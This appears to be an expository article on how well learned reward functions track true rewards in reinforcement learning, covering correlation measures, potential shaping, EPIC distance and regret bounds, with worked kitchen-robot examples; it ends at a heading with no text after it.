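# How well a learned reward function tracks the true reward, across environments and across trajectories

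## Learned rewards, true rewards and what a correlation between them says

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each step, and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can. The rule that computes the reward is the reward function. This rule is easy to write for chess, but nobody knows how to write it for most of what people want from a robot or a chatbot, so researchers fit a reward function to human data and train the agent on that. The fitted function is called the learned reward. The true reward is the function it should approximate, which expresses what the designer or user wants.

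Researchers often use a correlation to measure how well a learned reward function approximates the true one. They score a sample of behaviour with both functions and report how closely the two sets of scores move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation is easy to compute, but people can easily read too much into it.

### A robot in a kitchen

For a robot that has to put away one dish, the environment consists of the states it can be in (where it stands, where the dish is), the actions open to it (drive a metre, put the dish down), its starting position, and the dynamics, which give the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. For example, driving forward nearly always moves the robot forward on a dry floor, but on a wet floor the robot sometimes slides into the table. The environment, in this sense, does not include the reward. A policy is the agent's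 rule for acting, which gives the probability of each action in each state. A transition is one step, made up of a state, an action and the next state. A trajectory is a sequence of transitions, such as all the steps the robot takes to put the dish away.

Suppose the owner's true reward is 3 when the dish lands on its own shelf, 2 for another shelf, 1 for the counter, −10 if it breaks, and 0 for every other transition. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

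$$G(\tau)=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

With γ = 0.9, a robot that drives twice and shelves the dish on its third transition gets a return of 0.9² × 3 = 2.43. If it takes five transitions, it gets 0.9⁴ × 3 = 1.97. With γ = 1, both trajectories have a return of 3, so taking longer does not reduce the return. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, averaged over the random outcomes that the dynamics allow.

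### Three ways to learn a reward

The most direct way to learn a reward is regression on labels, in which somebody attaches a number to each observation or episode and a neural network learns to predict it. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) trains a small network to predict, from one image, the reward that a person sketched for that moment. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained models that take both video and text to give whole robot episodes a progress score from 1 to 5. The available recordings showed mostly successes, so they created failures by pairing a video with the wrong instruction or by cutting it short. The scale of the labels is often a problem. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (2019), annotators agreed well on which moments of an episode were better than others but not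 on the overall size of the numbers, so the researchers trained on the order within each episode instead of the values.

Preference comparisons ask only for the order. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. To turn the answers into a reward function they used the Bradley–Terry model. Write $\hat R(\sigma)$ for the learned reward summed over a clip σ. The model then gives the probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 as

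$$P(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2)=\frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma_1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma_1)}+e^{\hat R(\sigma_2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat R(\sigma_1)-\hat R(\sigma_2))}}$$

and training adjusts $\hat R$ until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. Equal totals predict a coin flip, a difference of 1 predicts 73% and a difference of 3 predicts 95%. Since only the difference enters, adding a constant to every step changes no prediction for clips of equal length, and the data cannot say what the constant should be. Christiano and colleagues simply normalized the learned reward to a mean of zero. They also allowed for a 10% chance of a random answer, because people make mistakes even on easy pairs. As a check they tried regression on the true totals of the clips. On simulated robots it worked much worse than comparisons; on Atari games neither method consistently won.

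Bradley–Terry is an assumption about how people make errors, and researchers do not always use it. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) use it for some of their simulated preferences, but where a language model supplies the labels, they assume that the option with the higher return is always preferred. The Bradley–Terry formula is also used to train chatbots, with the prompt as the state and the whole reply as a single action.

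Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward function that best explains a set of demonstrations. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem ill-posed, because several reward functions may have the same optimal policy. A reward of zero everywhere is a trivial solution, since it makes every policy optimal. More realistically, if a person always puts the dish on its own shelf, the robot can't tell whether another shelf is better than the counter. The algorithm therefore needs a way to handle the multiple reward functions that fit. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, mention Bayesian methods, which keep a probability distribution over the candidates, and maximum-entropy methods, which pick one. Observing the demonstrator in a second kitchen also helps. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active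 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), demonstrations under two sufficiently different dynamics can remove the ambiguity that a single fixed environment leaves.

### What stands in for the true reward

In a benchmark, the true reward is a piece of code that the experimenter hides from the agent, often uses to generate the training labels, and uses again for evaluation. Christiano and colleagues ran many of their experiments this way, with a synthetic labeller that always preferred the clip with the higher programmed reward. The experimenter decides what counts as the true reward. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large torques from the standard robot tasks they used, because a person watching a video cannot see torque. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured their method against two different true rewards in the same pandemic simulator. One trades the strictness of lockdown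 rules against infection rates, and the other encourages strict, steady rules even when infections are low. A learned reward that tracks one of these closely may well track the other poorly.

Research on robots that serve particular users relies on simulated users. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, explain that a real user's reward function is generally unknown, so experimenters draw a random set of weights over features such as path length and closeness to people, and use those weights to answer the questions a user would be asked. In language-model research, the usual substitute is a gold reward model, a large learned reward whose scores replace the human feedback (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025, *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

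The remaining option is to ask people directly. Lee and colleagues test reward models on 2,831 robot episodes with progress scores that humans have checked. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, compare a person's ranking of trajectories with the ranking a reward function implies. Such a correlation measures agreement with what people said, including their mistakes. Gleave and colleagues remark that comparison with a ground truth is rarely possible outside benchmarks. The cleanest correlations therefore come from tasks that did not need a learned reward.

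### Judging a reward by the policy it produces

The obvious way to test a learned reward is to train a policy on it and watch what the policy does. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method and say that most earlier work relied on it. It takes a lot of computation, because every candidate reward needs its own training run, and it can make a good reward look bad or a bad one look good.

A good reward can fail the test because training fails. For example, the robot may never reach the shelf while exploring, and so never learn that doing so is rewarded. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey of rewards that measure a robot's progress on its task, point out that policy results also depend on exploration, the policy's architecture, how episodes reset, and the dynamics. Someone who watches the robot bump into the table cannot tell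 which of these caused the failure, and so blames the reward function.

A bad learned reward can also pass a test based on rollouts. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, an agent can reach three states, and the user prefers A to B and B to C. The learned reward also ranks A first but puts C above B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, so its behaviour doesn't reveal the error. If the starting conditions or the dynamics then change so that A is unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least. In the kitchen, A is the dish's own shelf, B another shelf and C the counter, so the robot leaves the dish on the counter once the first shelf is full. No number of rollouts in the old kitchen would have revealed the error. Wilde and Alonso-Mora use their own example of a dish-carrying robot to make the same point, that good results in one kitchen give no direct information about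 another.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do not use rollouts, for two reasons. Training a policy in their simulators (pandemic rules, insulin doses, motorway traffic) takes a lot of computation. A trained policy also shows only the behaviour that the learned reward ranks highest, whereas a correlation reflects how the learned reward ranks the rest of the sample too.

### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall

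Suppose a learned reward for the kitchen robot scores breakages correctly but otherwise decreases as the robot drives farther. Here are five trajectories with their returns under the true and learned rewards, taking γ = 1.

| What the robot does | True return | Learned return |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the dish | −10 | −10 |
| Stands still | 0 | 3 |
| Leaves the dish on the counter | 1 | 2 |
| Puts it on another shelf | 2 | 1 |
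| Puts it on its own shelf | 3 | 0 |

Pearson's correlation measures how close the points lie to a rising straight line. For paired values x and y with means $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ it is

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

Both columns have mean −0.8. The numerator comes to 100.8 and the denominator to 110.8, so r = 0.91.

Spearman's ρ is Pearson's correlation applied to ranks. When no values tie, $\rho = 1-6\sum d_i^2/(n(n^2-1))$, where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of trajectory i and n is the number of trajectories. Ranked from lowest to highest, the five trajectories have true ranks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and learned ranks 1, 5, 4, 3, 2. The squared differences add up to 20, so ρ = 1 − 120/120 = 0.

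Kendall's τ is the number of trajectory pairs that the two functions order the same way, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. Five trajectories make ten pairs. The functions agree on the four pairs that include the trajectory with the broken dish and disagree on the other six, so τ = (4 − 6)/10 = −0.2.

The same table yields 0.91, 0 and −0.2, and a robot that chose among these trajectories by learned return would stand still. Pearson's correlation is high because both functions score one trajectory far from the rest, in the same direction, and that agreement has more weight in the calculation than all the disagreements about ordinary behaviour combined.

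Kendall's τ has the plainest reading of the three. Without ties, as *Rewarding DINO* (2026) notes in an evaluation of rewards predicted from images, a value of 0.5 means that 75% of the compared pairs are in the right order. Ties do occur, for instance between two short Atari clips in which nobody scores. Muslimani and colleagues therefore use a variant called tau-b:

$$\tau_b=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

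Here P is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, Q is the number they put in opposite orders, and $X_0$ and $Y_0$ are the numbers of pairs that tie in only one of the two rankings.

Each coefficient ignores some differences between the learned and true rewards. Adding a constant to all the learned scores, or multiplying them by a positive number, doesn't change Pearson's correlation. This is sensible because the same changes to a reward preserve its optimal policies, as Gleave and colleagues show for their setting (discounted, with no final step). But potential shaping, another way of rewriting a reward that preserves optimal policies, can change the correlation.

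The rank correlations, Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ, also ignore the distances between values, so stretching the learned scores without changing their order leaves both the same. When outcomes are uncertain, this can hide a real error. Muslimani and colleagues describe a car whose successful drive has return 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A policy that drives successfully nine times in ten and otherwise crashes has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so driving is better than staying parked. If a learned reward gives the crash −100 and leaves the other returns unchanged, the three trajectories keep their order and both rank correlations equal 1. But the expected return of driving under the learned reward is −1, so staying parked becomes the best policy.

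On the A, B, C example, by contrast, the rank correlations do better than the rollout. With one trajectory ending in each state, the functions agree on the order of two pairs out of three, so τ is 0.33 and ρ is 0.5. This works only because the sample contains trajectories that end in B and in C. An agent that always goes to A produces no such trajectories, and if every trajectory in a sample has the same return, the coefficients are undefined because their denominator is zero.

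A correlation between two reward functions thus also depends on the samples used to compute it. The distribution these samples come from is called the coverage distribution. In the kitchen example, all three coefficients become −1 if the broken-dish trajectory is removed, and +1 if only the broken-dish and standing-still trajectories are kept, although the reward functions stay the same. The samples may also be single transitions instead of whole trajectories, in which case the coefficients compare rewards, not returns. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compute their Kendall correlations over 500 trajectories, collected at successive stages of training a policy on the true reward. These correlations measure how closely a learned reward's ranking of those 500 trajectories matches the true reward's ranking. An agent trained on the learned reward may behave in ways that none of those trajectories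 contain.

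## Correlation over single transitions

The simplest way to compare two reward functions is to sample transitions, compute the reward each function gives to each transition, and take Pearson's correlation between the two lists of rewards. This doesn't require a trained policy or complete trajectories. But the correlation can be low for two reward functions that produce exactly the same behaviour, and high for two that produce opposite behaviour. Potential shaping causes both problems because it can change individual rewards a lot without changing which policies are best.

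### Potential shaping

A potential Φ assigns a number to every state. Potential shaping adds the discounted potential of the next state to each reward and subtracts the potential of the current state:

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Designers sometimes do this on purpose to give an agent hints. If the potential rises towards the shelf, the kitchen robot gains reward for each metre it moves closer and loses that reward when it moves back.

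To see why the best policies stay the same, add up the extra terms along a trajectory that visits the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and last states appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these terms cancel. In a task with no final step, with γ below 1 and a bounded potential, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero. That leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the robot starts. Shaping therefore changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best under any dynamics.

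Gleave and colleagues cite a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell that for any additive change other than potential shaping, there are a reward and dynamics for which none of the old optimal policies is still optimal. Positive scaling, like potential shaping, preserves optimal policies, so Gleave and colleagues call two bounded reward functions equivalent if multiplying one by a positive number and then shaping it with some bounded potential gives the other. Adding a constant c to every reward is potential shaping with a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state.

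A learned reward can include an unintended potential-based shaping term, for example because demonstrations of optimal behaviour fit a reward equally well with or without such a term.

### A kitchen with three places

Suppose a robot can be at the door, the table or the shelf. From each place, it can move to either of the others or stay. The true reward R is 1 for every transition that ends at the shelf and 0 for the rest. The discount factor γ is 0.5, and the potential is 0 at the door, 4 at the table and 2 at the shelf.

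| Transition | R | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | R′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| door → door | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| door → table | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| door → shelf | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| table → door | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| table → table | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| table → shelf | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| shelf → door | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| shelf → table | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| shelf → shelf | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The shelf is a better destination than the table, even though both have the same R′ value in each group of three rows. A robot at the table gets at best −2 on its next transition, while a robot at the shelf can stay there for 0. Under R′, going straight from the door to the shelf and staying has a return of 2, and stopping at the table first has a return of 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1. The two returns are also 2 and 1 under R.

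Now take the plain correlation, with equal weight on all nine transitions. R has mean 1/3 and variance 2/9, R′ has mean −2/3 and variance 32/9, and their covariance is 2/9. So

$$\rho=\frac{2/9}{\sqrt{2/9}\,\sqrt{32/9}}=\frac{2/9}{8/9}=0.25$$

This is the figure for two reward functions that agree about every policy. With a potential ten times as large, it falls to 0.03.

Plain correlation can just as easily make a wrong reward look accurate. The reward −R penalizes the robot for ending a transition at the shelf, so it ranks policies in exactly the reverse order of R. Adding the same potential as before to both R and −R gives two shaped rewards with a correlation of 0.875, because most of the variation in each comes from the potential they share. Judged by plain correlation, the reversed reward therefore looks far more accurate than a perfect one.

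### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues solve this by removing the potential from both rewards before correlating them, a method they call EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls EPIC the pioneering work on distances between rewards. It describes such distances as particularly suitable when a dataset includes the true rewards, because the comparison then doesn't require training a policy.

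First, choose a distribution over states and a distribution over actions. Let S and S′ be two independent random states from the first, and A a random action from the second. The canonical form of a reward function is

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

If m(s) is the average reward for moving from state s to a random next state, the formula adds γm(s′) to R and subtracts m(s) and a constant. The canonical form is therefore R shaped with m as the potential, so it has the same optimal policies as R.

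If R already contains a potential Φ, each of the four terms picks up something from it:

| Term | What Φ adds |
|---|---|
| R(s, a, s′) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| E[γR(s′, A, S′)] | γ²E[Φ(S′)] − γΦ(s′) |
| −E[R(s, A, S′)] | −γE[Φ(S′)] + Φ(s) |
| −E[γR(S, A, S′)] | −γ²E[Φ(S′)] + γE[Φ(S)] |

The second term cancels γΦ(s′), the third cancels −Φ(s), and the γ² terms cancel each other. This leaves γE[Φ(S)] − γE[Φ(S′)], which is zero because S and S′ have the same distribution. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) calls this remainder residual shaping when the two distributions differ. If the remainder is the same for every transition, it does not affect Pearson's correlation, which is unchanged by adding a constant.

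The last term of the canonical form is optional for the same reason, as Adeniji, Xie and Abbeel (2022) point out in *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching*. They use EPIC to pick which of a robot's pretrained skills fits a new task, minimizing the distance directly. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) also uses the distance as an optimization objective.

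The next step is to sample transitions from the coverage distribution, compute Pearson's correlation ρ between the two canonical forms, and convert it to a Pearson distance:

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

In the three-place kitchen, with equal probability on each place, the average reward under R for leaving any place is 1/3. The canonical form is therefore R − 1/3, which is 2/3 for transitions that end at the shelf and −1/3 for the others.

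Under R′ the averages are 4/3 for the door, −8/3 for the table and −2/3 for the shelf, and the average over all nine transitions is −2/3. For the move from door to table, the canonical form is

$$2+0.5\times\left(-\tfrac{8}{3}\right)-\tfrac{4}{3}-0.5\times\left(-\tfrac{2}{3}\right)=-\tfrac{1}{3}$$

and for the move from door to shelf it is

$$2+0.5\times\left(-\tfrac{2}{3}\right)-\tfrac{4}{3}-0.5\times\left(-\tfrac{2}{3}\right)=\tfrac{2}{3}$$

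The canonical values for the other seven transitions also match those for R, so the correlation is 1, up from a plain correlation of 0.25, and the distance is 0. For the shaped copy of −R, every canonical value has the opposite sign, so the correlation is −1 and the distance is 1.

Removing the potential this way spreads an error in one reward to others. Suppose a learned reward equals R except that it gives 3 too much for moving from the table to the door. This raises the average reward of leaving the table by 1. Apart from a constant, the canonical form of every transition out of the table then falls by 1, and that of every transition into the table rises by 0.5. Gleave and colleagues prove that the size of this effect grows with the probability of the faulty transition, and they recommend broad distributions so that no single transition matters too much. But broad distributions with independent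 S and S′ include transitions that can never happen in the environment, which led others to design distances based on the dynamics.

### Reading a distance as a correlation

Papers usually report D. To get the correlation back, use

$$\rho=1-2D^2$$

A distance of 0.1 corresponds to a correlation of 0.98, 0.3 to 0.82, and 0.5 to 0.5. A correlation of zero gives a distance of 0.71, not 1, so it is easy to mistake unrelated rewards for modestly similar ones. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), for instance, unrelated rewards are about 0.7 apart.

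A distance is useful because adding two distances gives an upper bound on a third. If a learned reward is within 0.1 of a stand-in for the true reward, and the stand-in is within 0.1 of the true reward, then the learned reward is within 0.2 of the true reward. Equivalently, if both of the first two pairs have a correlation of 0.98, the learned and true rewards have a correlation of at least 0.92. This holds only if all the distances use the same distributions. The bound helps when the true reward is hard to query and a stand-in, such as a gold reward model, is easy to query, although someone still has to establish how far the stand-in is from the true reward.

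### Rewards that only mark a goal

For some tasks the formula becomes much simpler. In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated humanoid robot with rewards from CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and sentences into vectors that can be compared. The learned reward was the similarity between an image of the robot and a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The true reward was 1 in states that humans labeled as goal states and 0 in all others.

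Both rewards depend only on the state the robot ends up in. In that case the canonical form is the reward minus its mean, so EPIC gives the same result as plain correlation. (Two such rewards cannot differ by a potential anyway, unless the potential is the same everywhere.) Since the true reward has only two values, the correlation is

$$\rho=\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat R)}}\;\Big(\mathbb{E}[\hat R\mid\text{goal}]-\mathbb{E}[\hat R\mid\text{not goal}]\Big)$$

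where $\hat R$ is the learned reward. Rocamonde and colleagues read it as a measure of how well CLIP separates goal states from the rest.

Suppose a learned reward in the three-place kitchen gives 0 for arriving at the door, 0.5 for the table and 1 for the shelf. Its mean is 1 in the goal state and 0.25 outside it. The variance is 2/9 for the true reward and 1/6 for the learned one, so ρ = 1.155 × 0.75 = 0.87 and D = 0.26.

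By the same formula, the correlation also depends heavily on the fraction p of sampled states that are goal states, because the variance of the true reward is p(1 − p). Suppose the learned reward is on average two within-group standard deviations higher in goal states than in other states. The correlation is then 0.71 if p = 0.5 but 0.20 if p = 0.01, although the learned reward separates the two groups equally well in both cases. Rocamonde and colleagues took the images for their humanoid tasks from policies saved during one training run, so the share of goal states in their sample depended on how often those policies succeeded.

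### What a small distance guarantees

The main theorem of Gleave and colleagues concerns regret, the true return lost by following the learned reward's best policy. For finite numbers of states and actions,

$$G_R(\pi^*_R)-G_R(\pi^*_{\hat R})\;\le\;\frac{16\,K\,\|R\|_2}{1-\gamma}\,D$$

Here $G_R$ is the expected return under the true reward, and $\pi^*_R$ and $\pi^*_{\hat R}$ are optimal policies for the true and the learned reward. The norm $\|R\|_2$ is the root mean square of the true reward over the coverage distribution. $K$ must be large enough that, at every time step, neither optimal policy makes any transition more than $K$ times as likely as the coverage distribution does. If an optimal policy uses a transition to which the coverage distribution gives zero probability, no $K$ is large enough and there is no bound.

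The 16 comes from three steps. Take the canonical forms of both rewards and rescale each to a root mean square of 1.

1. For one policy, the returns under the two rescaled rewards differ by at most K/(1 − γ) times the average absolute difference between the rewards. The regret argument uses this twice, which gives a factor of 2.
2. The average absolute difference is at most the root mean square difference, which equals 2D. This gives another factor of 2.
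3. Undoing the rescaling multiplies everything by the norm of the canonical form of R, which is at most 4 times the norm of R itself.

The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99, K = 10 and D = 0.036, the right-hand side is 16 × 10 × 0.036/0.01 = 576 times the norm. Gleave and colleagues measured that distance for a reward learned by regression in their PointMaze study, and it corresponds to a correlation of 0.997. If every true reward is either 1 or −1, the norm is 1 and all returns lie between −100 and 100. Regret then cannot exceed 200, so a bound of 576 gives no information.

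The bound is below 200 only if D is under 0.0125, which requires a correlation above 0.9997. Limiting the regret to a tenth of the range requires a correlation of about 0.999997. Stopping before the third step gives a sharper bound, with 4 in place of 16 and the norm of the canonical form in place of the norm of R. If that norm is also 1, the bound is 144, which is still most of the range.

K = 10 is also optimistic. In the three-place kitchen, the best policy stays at the shelf, so it always makes the same transition. Uniform coverage gives that transition a probability of 1/9, so K is already 9. With uniform coverage of ten states and four actions, K can reach 400.

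Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) raise two further problems in *STARC*. First, the norm of R may have little to do with the gap between the best and worst possible returns. In the kitchen, R has a norm of 0.58 and R′ a norm of 2, so the bound is more than three times as loose if R′ is the true reward, even though the regret is the same. They argue that regret should be compared with the gap in returns, and prove that EPIC gives no bound of that kind, whatever the dynamics. Second, the second step above works only if the coverage distribution is the same as the distribution used to compute the canonical form, in which s and s′ are independent. In nearly all the experiments of Gleave and colleagues, the coverage distribution consists of transitions that follow the dynamics, so the proof as written does not cover those distances.

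In practice, EPIC distance predicts regret better than its theorem guarantees. A policy trained on the PointMaze reward with D = 0.036 did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random environments and found a correlation of 0.778 between EPIC distance and regret. This is useful evidence, but the differences between random rewards in random environments may not resemble the errors of a learned reward.

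### Why a large distance guarantees nothing

A distance that has to work in every environment cannot give a lower bound on regret, so a large distance does not guarantee any regret. Gleave and colleagues show this with an environment that moves to a random state whatever the agent does. Every policy there has the same expected return, so the regret is zero for any learned reward, including −R, which is at the maximum distance of 1 from the true reward R. Skalse and colleagues prove a lower bound on worst-case regret, but for distances that they define relative to one environment's dynamics.

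A reward may be far from the true one and still train a good policy. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, which covers methods that revise a reward function over several rounds, reports data consistent with this. It gives the EPIC distance between each round's best reward and the benchmark's own reward. Being closer to the benchmark's reward did not predict a better score. The rank correlation between distance and score was −0.08 on one set of robot tasks and +0.08 on another, though it reached ±0.4 on individual tasks.

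### The PointMass comparison

Gleave and colleagues also tested EPIC on hand-designed rewards, where they knew in advance which ones were equivalent. In their PointMass task, an agent accelerates left or right along a line and tries to reach the origin. The first reward is 1 within 0.05 of the origin and 0 elsewhere. The second is a shaped version of the first, which adds the change in distance from the origin. The third is minus the distance from the origin. Each comes with and without a penalty on squared acceleration. They generated the coverage distribution with a policy that takes random actions.

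EPIC gave the equivalent rewards a distance below 0.001, effectively zero. Two simpler methods tested for comparison both failed on an equivalent pair.

The nearest-point method searches for the potential and scale that bring one reward as close as possible to the other, then divides the remaining gap by the gap between the other reward and a reward of zero. Equivalent rewards should have a distance of 0, but the result was 0.58 because gradient descent did not find the right potential. This distance is not a Pearson distance, so the conversion formula does not apply. The full set of comparisons took 31 hours, compared with less than two for EPIC.

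The other method computes the Pearson distance between the returns of whole episodes. It gave a distance of 0.56, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.37, for two rewards that have the same optimal policies. The correlation is low because PointMass episodes start in random states, so the $-\Phi(s_0)$ that shaping adds to the return varies between episodes.

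## Correlation over whole trajectories

Training adjusts a policy to raise its expected return, so individual rewards matter only through their sum. This is a good reason to compare returns instead of rewards, even though comparing returns gave the misleading result in PointMass.

Gleave and colleagues call the method Episode Return Correlation. It computes the return of each trajectory in a sample under both reward functions, then takes the Pearson correlation between the two lists of returns. If every trajectory's learned return is its true return times a positive number, plus a constant, the correlation is 1. The same relationship then holds for every policy's expected return, so the two reward functions have the same best policies. Correlation over single transitions is not linked as directly to which policies are best.

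In *FOUNDER*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots on tasks described in words, using the predicted number of steps to a goal state as a penalty. They averaged the learned and true rewards over each trajectory, instead of adding them up, and found a mean rank correlation of 0.54 across seven control tasks. Four other methods had correlations between −0.02 and 0.40. The lowest came from a version of FOUNDER that replaced the predicted number of steps with a measure of how similar the current state is to the goal. A robot trained to run with this version sometimes stood still.

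Average reward per step and undiscounted return rank trajectories identically if all the trajectories have the same length. If the lengths vary, the two rankings can differ a lot. For example, if the kitchen robot gets −1 per step until the dish is put away, a 10-step trajectory and a 100-step one both average −1, but their returns are −10 and −100.

### When trajectories start in different states

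In a discounted task with no final step, potential shaping subtracts the potential of the start state, $\Phi(s_0)$, from the return. If every trajectory starts in the same state, shaping subtracts the same constant from every return, so the correlation doesn't change. If start states vary, shaping can change the correlation to almost any value between −1 and 1.

Suppose half the trajectories start at the door and half at the table. The returns under two reward functions each have variance 1, are uncorrelated, and don't depend on the starting place. Now shape both rewards with a potential of c at the door and 0 everywhere else. Every trajectory from the door loses c under both rewards, which adds c²/4 to both variances and to the covariance:

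$$\rho=\frac{c^2/4}{1+c^2/4}$$

With c = 2 the correlation is 0.5, and with c = 20 it is 0.99. If one reward gets the potential c and the other −c, the figures are −0.5 and −0.99. The best policies under each reward are the same as before. (The potential must differ between start states for this to work. The same value at all of them would only subtract a constant.)

The simplest remedy is to compare only trajectories that share a start state, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do. If there are several start states, one can subtract the average return for each start state from the returns of the trajectories that begin there, then correlate the differences.

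Episodes that stop after T steps have a second problem, because the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ remains in the return. With γ = 0.99, $\gamma^T$ is still 0.61 after 50 steps, but 0.00004 after 1,000. Shaping can therefore change the correlation of short recordings, even when they all start in the same state, if the task continues after the experimenter stops recording.

### Why steps can agree and returns disagree

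Suppose the true and learned rewards both penalize the kitchen robot for jolting the dish. The jolt penalty is the same in both rewards, has variance 1, and is independent from step to step. The true reward also includes a small penalty for motor noise, which is constant within a trajectory but varies between trajectories. The learned reward doesn't depend on noise, but is slightly higher at every step if the kitchen is brightly lit. Noise and light are unrelated, and each contributes a variance of only 0.01.

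At a single step, the covariance is 1 and both variances are 1.01, so the correlation is 1/1.01 = 0.99. Over T steps without discounting, the independent jolts add up to a variance of T. The constant offset is multiplied by T, so its variance is multiplied by T². The correlation of returns is therefore

$$\rho_{\text{return}}=\frac{T}{T+0.01\,T^2}=\frac{1}{1+0.01\,T}$$

The correlation between the learned and true rewards over whole trajectories is 0.5 at 100 steps and 0.09 at 1,000. The two rewards match almost perfectly at each step, but the learned reward hardly helps to identify which long trajectory is better.

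More generally, if $R_t$ and $\hat R_t$ are the true and learned rewards at step t, the covariance of two undiscounted returns is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(G,\hat G)=\sum_{t}\sum_{u}\mathrm{Cov}(R_t,\hat R_u)$$

and each variance is a double sum of the same form. With 1,000 steps there are a million terms. Only the 1,000 with t = u compare rewards at the same step, and the per-step correlation leaves out the other 999,000. Errors that persist from step to step appear in nearly all of those, so even small ones can dominate the return.

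Discounting limits how far the correlation falls as trajectories get longer. For an infinite trajectory, the formula above holds with T replaced by (1 + γ)/(1 − γ). This expression equals 19 for γ = 0.9, which gives a correlation of 0.84, and 199 for γ = 0.99, which gives 0.33.

Two rewards can also be nearly uncorrelated at single steps but strongly correlated over long trajectories. Suppose they share the constant offset, of variance 0.01, but each has an independent fluctuation of variance 1 at every step. The fluctuations largely cancel over a long trajectory, but the shared offset does not.

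| Steps | Same jolts, different offsets | Different fluctuations, same offset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

Shaping also lowers the per-step correlation without affecting the correlation of returns. In the three-place kitchen, the correlation is 0.25 over single transitions but 1 for returns if all trajectories start at the door and never end.

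Rank correlations over steps have the same problem. Suppose one trajectory has true rewards of 2, 0 and 0, and another has 1, 1 and 1, so their returns are 2 and 3. A learned reward equal to the square of the true reward ranks all six steps correctly, so Spearman's ρ over them is 1. But the learned returns are 4 and 3, which reverses the ranking of the two trajectories.

### Correlation within one trajectory

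One can also correlate the learned and true rewards along a single trajectory, then average the correlation over many trajectories. This measures whether the learned reward rises and falls when the true reward does.

For example, suppose the true rewards along a trajectory are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 3, because the dish reaches its shelf on the fifth step, but the learned reward gives the 3 on the third step. The undiscounted returns are equal, but the correlation within the trajectory is −0.25. We should expect errors like this when a reward is fitted to comparisons of clips, because the labels depend on each clip's total reward, not on how that reward is spread over its steps.

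The within-trajectory correlation does not show which trajectory is better. Adding a different constant to the rewards in each trajectory, or multiplying them by a different positive number, leaves it unchanged. In the example with motor noise and lighting, it is exactly 1 for every trajectory, including the 1,000-step ones whose returns have a correlation of 0.09.

The correlation is also undefined for any trajectory along which one of the rewards is constant. If the true reward is 0 except at the goal, every trajectory that misses the goal drops out of the average. Shaping affects this correlation as much as it affects the correlation over single transitions. A robot in the three-place kitchen goes from the door to the table, then to the shelf, and stays there for one step. It gets 0, 1 and 1 under R and 2, −2 and 0 under the shaped copy R′. The correlation between those sequences is −0.87,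 although the two rewards have the same best policies.

### Three kinds of agreement, measured separately

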